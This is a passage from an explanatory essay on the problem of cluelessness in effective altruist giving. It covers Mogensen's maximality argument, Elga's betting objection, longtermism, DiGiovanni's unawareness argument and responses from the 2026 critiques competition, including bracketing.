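3. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational donor has imprecise credences about them.
4. These credences are spread widely enough that at least one function in the representor ranks Make-A-Wish above the Against Malaria Foundation.
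5. The maximality rule is correct.

It follows that the donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse, and may give to either.

The first premise describes the donor that effective altruists usually have in mind. The argument need not apply to donors with other concerns, but the question was what impartial concern requires.

In the invented example, a change in population was worth 100 times the direct benefit. If it were worth less than 12.5 times the direct benefit, giving would be better than not giving for every value of *r* from 0.4 to 0.6, and the donor could rank the two options despite the imprecision. Someone who thinks that population effects soon fade, or who gives later generations much less weight, can therefore resist the argument by rejecting its second premise. Mogensen defends the premise by pointing to the stakes of human extinction.

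Lewis rejects the third premise. He might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5 per cent or 70 per cent, but he would usually find one of these more reasonable than the other. If a donor can tell, even roughly, which functions in the representor are more plausible, the donor can take a weighted average of them. Someone replying to ben.smith's post objects that the weights would be as arbitrary as the original numbers. That is a fair worry, but a donor who refuses to use weights takes the most far-fetched function in the set as seriously as the most sensible one.

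Mogensen admits that he can't prove the fourth premise. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how wide a range imprecise credences should cover. One proposal is that they should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn in which each biased coin is matched by one equally biased the other way. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, but the right credence in heads is exactly one half. Mogensen also doubts that people always know what their evidence is. His case for the premise therefore rests largely on intuition, which he considers strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it.

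Lewis shares the intuition, once he grants that credences should be imprecise, but he questions how much should depend on it. Under the maximality rule, a single function can block a comparison. Suppose a donor settles on *r* = 0.55, which makes giving worth 5. If the donor then gives 1 per cent weight to the possibility that *r* should be 0.4, the expected value falls only to 4.88. But if the donor puts 0.4 into a representor alongside 0.55, the rule no longer favours giving. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* adds that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible functions, so a verdict may depend on where the line happens to be drawn. In the bednets example, a representor that runs from 0.49 to 0.6 favours giving, but extending it down to 0.48 removes that verdict.

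Exact credences have a similar weakness, since the verdict also changes when a donor's single estimate drops from 0.49 to 0.48. But a donor with exact credences can at least learn from evidence. Lewis imagines that several studies, and then a systematic review, all find that the Against Malaria Foundation increases population growth. Even then, a representor might contain a function that puts the probability below one half. The donor could exclude such functions, but it is hard to see on what principle. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because Mogensen lacks the theory he would need either to prove the premise or to say what evidence would make it false.

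Mogensen does not insist on the fifth premise, saying only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out. The rule's main attraction is that it never produces a preference between two acts when the functions disagree about them. His own liberal rule might forbid giving to Make-A-Wish once other charities are available. A function that ranks the bednets below Make-A-Wish because it counts population growth as a harm will probably rank family planning above both. But Mogensen isn't sure that any real family planning programme has good enough evidence behind it to be ranked that way.

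Mogensen also considers a cautious rule, Γ-maximin, under which people should choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. In the bednets example, the donor should not give, since 0 is better than −7. He rejects the rule because it requires everyone to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct.

### Passing up a sure $5

The best-known objection to permissive rules like maximality comes from Elga. In his example, someone who cares only about money is offered two bets on whether it rains tomorrow, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows all this in advance and learns nothing about the weather between the bets. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

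If *p* is the probability of rain, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6, and Bet B if *p* is above 0.4, so anyone with an exact credence will want at least one of them. But if someone's credence ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, Bet A is worth between −$5 and +$12.50 and Bet B between −$7.50 and +$10. The maximality rule, applied to each bet in turn, permits this person to refuse both and forgo the $5 that taking both would guarantee, which Elga finds absurd.

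A defender of imprecise credences might say that anyone who refuses Bet A must then accept Bet B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who also cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same payoffs whether she has just refused Bet A or was never offered it, and he doesn't see how rationality could require her to accept it in only one of these situations. The defender might instead suggest betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent. But if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it is also too vague to justify exact betting odds. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

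Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, disagree with Elga and argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, by Chandler, also rejects Elga's conclusion. Grilo (2026) defends Elga in a forum post, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. In the discussion under that post, in July 2026, Michael St Jules suggested that anyone who knows both bets are coming should accept Bet A, because that makes it impossible to end up refusing both. Grilo objected that imprecise credences were supposed to leave Bet A optional. St Jules answered that Bet A would be optional if it were offered alone, but isn't optional here because both bets are coming.

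Donors can face the same trap. In the invented example, the bednets are worth 1 + 40(2*r* − 1) and family planning is worth 1 − 40(2*r* − 1), so giving to both is worth exactly 2, whatever *r* is. A donor who considers each appeal separately may refuse both and miss this certain gain. A donor who plans the whole budget at once will see that funding both is better than funding neither, but will still be clueless about whether to fund both or only the bednets, because funding both is worth 2 and funding only the bednets is worth between −7 and +9. Planning ahead therefore answers Elga's objection, but it doesn't help a donor choose between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, because a single choice between them offers no certain gain to miss.

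If Elga is right that credences must be exact, Mogensen's argument fails. For the same reason, Grilo dismisses a more recent argument for cluelessness, based on outcomes that people have not thought of. But Elga says that people with the same evidence might be allowed different exact credences. A donor who accepts his conclusion has to choose an exact value for *r*, but is no closer to knowing whether it should be 0.4 or 0.6.

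Mogensen himself is inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist rankings are correct, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them while giving weight to long-run effects and accounting for how uncertain those effects are. He compares his belief to others that philosophers keep even though they have no good answer to the sceptic. He concedes that this comparison will not reassure people who already doubt effective altruism.

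### Careers, caffeine and taxes

Greaves ends her paper by doubting whether she has found the source of donors' discomfort. Choosing a degree course, accepting a job, giving up caffeine and raising taxes to pay for schools can all meet her three conditions for complex cluelessness. Most people accept that they will have to use some judgement, and then make the choice. Some agonise over every such choice, but Greaves regards this as closer to an illness than to good reasoning. She concludes that either donors who feel paralysed are making the same mistake, or her conditions do not explain what troubles them.

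A commenter, Halstead, turned this into an objection in the discussion under Pablo (2019), *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, another forum post. Halstead wrote that similar arguments seem to show that people are clueless about what is good for themselves, but that he was still not going to wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. Max Daniel replied that people know much more about their own futures. Someone who comes to hate a new job can notice and quit, but someone who rescues a drowning child can do little if the child grows up to be a dictator. A person's life is also short compared with the future of humanity, so indirect effects have less time to build up.

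This is a good reason to feel calmer about jobs and caffeine than about bednets, but it helps less with public policy. A government that goes to war or changes how it funds schools also affects who is born, how many people there are and how fast technology develops, and it can't undo those effects if they turn out badly. Few people conclude that they have no idea whether to support a war or a school budget, but that may be because they overlook the long-run effects that trouble Greaves's donor. If so, their calm isn't evidence that the donor is mistaken.

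## What a donor should do: the proposals and their critics

In her 2020 talk, Greaves describes five ways a donor could respond to cluelessness about bednets: refine the cost-effectiveness analysis, give up on effective altruism, make bold estimates of everything, ignore whatever they cannot estimate, or switch to projects aimed at the far future. She sets aside refinements of the kind GiveWell makes because they leave out population size in later generations. She takes the other four options seriously and is most inclined towards switching to far-future projects.

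### Giving up, guessing and the lamppost

Greaves understands why people give up, because confidence in aid made her a serious donor. As a college tutor she gave no more than £10 or £20 a month, since she worried that aid didn't work. Then a student told her about GiveWell, and she felt sure enough to consider giving 10 per cent of her salary. A donor who loses that confidence may well wonder why they aren't paying off the mortgage instead. Greaves hopes this is the wrong response, but she does not argue against it in the talk. Cluelessness is not a reason to prefer the mortgage either, since money kept at home also affects later generations in ways nobody can foresee. Someone who gives up needs another reason, such as a special concern for their own family.

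A donor who prefers bold estimates would build what Greaves calls an "uber-analysis", with a best guess for every effect until the end of time. Greaves is uneasy about such guesses, partly because donors who guess differently may work against each other. If one donor spends 20 per cent of a salary on increasing the population and another spends as much on reducing it, their gifts cancel out. Greaves thinks they would do better to talk, and perhaps fund something else they can agree on.

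Talking might not be enough, judging by the invented figures from earlier. A donor who puts *r*, the probability that a larger population would be good, at 0.6 values a gift to bednets at +9 and a gift to family planning at −7. A donor who puts *r* at 0.4 values bednets at −7 and family planning at +9. If each funds their favourite, each values the total at 2. If both fund a third charity, and each values a gift to it at 3, each values the total at 6. But whatever one donor does, the other thinks they can gain 6 by switching from the third charity to their favourite. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the donors would need an agreement that each could trust the other to keep. People who give to opposing political parties have the same problem, so it isn't an objection specific to guessing about the far future.

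Ignoring effects we can't estimate is like searching under a lamppost because it is too dark to see anywhere else. Greaves finds this tempting but thinks it is wrong. She imagines a red button that, if pressed, will set off a nuclear explosion in 2,000 years and kill millions of people. Anyone who knew this would have an overwhelming reason not to press it, so harm in the distant future still matters. However, the person at the button knows what it will do, so someone who ignores only effects whose direction nobody can estimate can still agree not to press it.

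### Aiming at the far future

Greaves tentatively concludes that cluelessness, which critics often use as an objection to longtermism, instead supports it. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do or, in its strong form, that they matter most. She argues that most of the expected value of a gift for bednets comes from its effects on later generations, which matter as much as effects on people alive now, but donors can't tell whether those effects are good or bad. Donors who care about all the effects of their gifts should therefore look for gifts whose far-future effects are easier to judge. Greaves expects to find them among projects designed to influence the far future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction or improving long-lasting political institutions.

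As Bostrom's calculation suggested, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could be worth a great deal. But high stakes don't make it clearer whether a project would raise or lower that risk. Suppose a project has a probability *q* of lowering the risk and otherwise raises it by the same amount. If the change is worth *S*, the project's expected value is *S*(2*q* − 1). If the plausible values of *q* run from 0.55 to 0.8, the expected value is positive whatever the size of *S*. If they run from 0.45 to 0.8, it could be positive or negative, so the donor is clueless again, and a larger *S* only makes the possible gains and losses bigger. Greaves's argument therefore depends on finding projects that are clearly more likely to help than to harm.

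Mogensen sees no good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk achieve their ultimate aims, and he doesn't expect any soon. The idea that people could deliberately improve the future of civilisation arguably took hold only in the Enlightenment, so nobody has had time to observe long-run results. Donors have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where researchers can check them.

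Friederich thinks such projects are also prone to backfire. He says a medieval peasant had no systematic way to improve life centuries later. People today may be better placed, if extinction is unusually likely or if a new technology is about to lock in humanity's values for millions of years. But even then, many fairly reliable causal links would combine in ways that are hard to predict. His main example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. If the research showed that the method was feasible, governments might plan for it and eventually use it. But once they see it as an option, they may do less to cut emissions, and the particles would also change rainfall. Researchers can study the Against Malaria Foundation's past work for side effects, but even a small trial of geoengineering could weaken the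 resolve to cut emissions.

Friederich sees the same danger in trying to make advanced AI safe by developing it before less careful competitors do. Doing so could create the technology before anyone has a reliable way to prevent a catastrophe.

These examples show that projects aimed at the far future can go badly wrong, but Friederich has chosen projects with fairly obvious risks. In the discussion under Greaves's talk, one commenter said they often couldn't tell longtermist projects from PlayPumps. These were children's roundabouts that were supposed to pump water for African villages but worked less well than the hand pumps they replaced. Another commenter replied with suggestions from the philosopher William MacAskill, including very reliable protective equipment for pandemics and larger stockpiles of food. A food stockpile seems less likely to do serious harm, although people who feel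 safer might take fewer precautions. Friederich accepts that some projects may carry no such risk, but finds it surprisingly hard to think of good candidates.

Donors who move their money from bednets to reducing extinction risk still need to know whether extra lives are good in themselves. The question may be easier here, though, because someone who worries about overpopulation can also believe that human extinction would be a disaster.

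### Unawareness

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) extends the problem to every act that people judge by its total consequences. His argument concerns unawareness, which means being unable to list all the possible outcomes of an act, or to describe them finely enough to evaluate them. It has three premises:

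1. Normative: to be justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds, people must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. Conceptual: if people understand the possible consequences too coarsely, they have no basis for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower, or the same.
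3. Empirical: people's understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

On DiGiovanni's view, nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. In Greaves's example, particular arguments about population leave the donor unable to judge whether to give. DiGiovanni thinks the donor would still be unable to judge if demographers and philosophers settled those arguments, because the gift might have important effects that nobody has thought of or can picture in enough detail. He thinks Greaves's proposal to focus on the far future doesn't help either. He models a project meant to reduce the risk from AI and concludes that it is good on some reasonable estimates and bad on others, with no principled way to weigh them. He does not think that nothing matters, since people can still follow rules against dishonesty or act out of compassion.

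The most direct objection to the normative premise is that some acts obviously have better consequences than others, so any argument against this must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which act has better total consequences, because this depends on weighing far more effects than anyone can survey. This is a good answer for bednets, where only the benefit to the child is obvious. It is harder to accept for the Holocaust, a case Lenman's critics and defenders have argued over. DiGiovanni can condemn the Holocaust on other moral grounds, but his conclusion implies that its total consequences do not justify preferring that it had never happened.

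In the 2025 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill reject the conceptual premise. As DiGiovanni summarises their answer, unawareness threatens exact expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases people lack information about what might happen but can still make trade-offs between the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least say exactly what the possibilities are. "The population is larger in 2300", for example, could describe a thriving world or a miserable one. To value it, a donor would have to decide how likely each version is, including versions nobody has imagined. Greaves and MacAskill could tell the donor to estimate an average anyway, and DiGiovanni would call any such estimate arbitrary. This would be the same dispute as the one between Lewis and Mogensen, except that unawareness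 makes a particular number harder to defend.

MacAskill and Nate Soares reply to the empirical premise by arguing that if people have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall, they should expect the effects to cancel out, as in the case of the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this isn't enough to make the good and bad effects exactly equal, and that discovering a new effect should also change what people expect of the effects they haven't discovered. Robi Rahman, a commenter, thought this was great news, because people could then correct their estimates in whatever direction the discovery suggested. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests several directions at once, and that it is unclear how to combine them.

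How serious this is depends on how often new discoveries overturn old conclusions. DiGiovanni points out that effective altruists have repeatedly found considerations that made a good project look harmful, or the reverse, but he admits that people have different intuitions about what this implies. Another critic, Ngo, objects that people face unawareness in ordinary decisions too, and presumably aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni thinks the difference is one of degree. Two acts become incomparable when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, and he thinks this happens when we judge effects on the whole future but not when we face much simpler problems.

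Donors who reject the argument should still care which premise is wrong, because what they should do with their money depends on it. If the normative premise is false because people may set aside effects they are clueless about, donors should arguably fund near-term causes such as bednets. If the conceptual premise is false because people should always form a best guess, donors need to include even far-fetched considerations in that guess. If the empirical premise is false because cautious acts are an exception to it, donors might do best to save their money until they know more.

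### The 2026 competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, to DiGiovanni's argument. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* listed prizes from Macroscopic Ventures of $2,500 for the best essay and up to $50,000 for a decisive objection or a new solution as promising as the existing ones. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They awarded the smaller prizes but withheld the large one, which remains open, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three had already written about cluelessness as a serious problem, so their decision is better evidence of how hard they are to persuade than of whether the argument is sound.

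Elliott Thornley won first prize, partly for arguing that DiGiovanni's conclusion could be false even if his premises are true. Suppose someone is so unsure about a claim that their representor includes probabilities from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. They can take a gamble that saves 100 people if the claim is true, take a gamble that saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain rescue on every function. But if they toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, they save 50 people in expectation, however likely the claim is. So they are justified in preferring the coin toss to the certain rescue. More generally, under standard assumptions, whenever an act is not the best on any function, some random mixture of other acts is better on all of them.

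This gives the bednets donor some guidance. In the invented example, a coin toss between bednets and family planning is worth 1 whatever *r* is, so it is better than giving nothing. But it doesn't help the donor choose between the two charities, since each is best for some values of *r*. Thornley suggests choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one probability function, such as the one people would use if forced to name exact probabilities. That largely returns the donor to bold estimates. Clifton thinks being best on one function is very weak support for an act, because the same act may look terrible on another.

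Magnus Vinding shared second prize for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which criticises the maximality rule. The rule permits doing nothing even when an act might save a group of people from lifelong torture and, on the most pessimistic estimate, would add a nanosecond of torture. Vinding thinks one act can instead be better than another to some degree. For cases where the expected value could be positive or negative, he illustrates this with a score equal to the midpoint of the range divided by half its width. For bednets, the range from −7 to +9 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 8, so the score is 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the effects on population were ten times as large, the score would fall to 0.0125, but it would still favour giving.

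The sign of the score depends on where the range ends. If the lowest plausible value of *r* were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the range would run from −11 to +9 and the score would be −0.1. Clifton objects that in practice the boundaries are too fuzzy to say even whether one act is better to some degree. Vinding accepts that the scores can be vague, but he expects this to prevent a verdict only when they are close to zero, as the bednets' score is.

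### Setting aside the unknown

The other second-prize essay defends a version of bracketing, a more careful way of focusing on the effects we can assess. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) proposed that people base their decisions on the effects they are not clueless about. The paper divides effects by who benefits. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which act is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined effect is clear, and relies on what is best for those groups.

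*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains the difference with an example involving three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cal. The chance of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, and the numbers show how well off each person would be.

| Act and weather | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, rain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, no rain | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, rain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
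| B, no rain | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ann is better off with A. Ben's prospects are better with A only if the chance of rain is above two thirds, and Cal's only if it is below one third, so nobody can say which act is better for either of them. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set Ben and Cal aside and choose A because it is better for Ann. Under top-down bracketing, we consider all three together and choose B, because the total is 20 with B and 11 with A, whatever the weather. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. Impartial Partially replies that our reasons to help come from individual people. Ann has a complaint if we choose B, but neither Ben nor Cal has a clear complaint if we choose A.

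Mogensen is not entirely convinced. He suggests giving the name Twiggy to whoever would end up with 20 if we chose B. Twiggy is Cal if it rains and Ben if it doesn't, and either way gets nothing if we choose A. Twiggy has a clear complaint against A, so the verdict depends on how we pick out the people whose complaints count.

Both versions of bracketing can also produce cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues respond by extending bracketing to sequences of choices in a way that stops people from trading themselves into a loss.

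DiGiovanni once also worried that people could choose which effects to set aside to get the answer they want. A donor might count only the lives that bednets save, but might just as well set those aside and count a small reduction in the chance of a vast, happy future. *Impartial Partially* argues that dividing effects by person prevents this, because the donor has to consider everything the gift does to each person before setting anyone aside.

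*Impartial Partially* argues that bottom-up bracketing favours the Against Malaria Foundation over Make-A-Wish, even if donors are clueless about the long-run effects of both. The argument works if the donor can set aside everyone in the far future. The essay made DiGiovanni more sympathetic to the bottom-up version, but he doubts that version will tell donors what to do. He thinks a gift for bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that donors are still clueless about how to weigh one group against the other.
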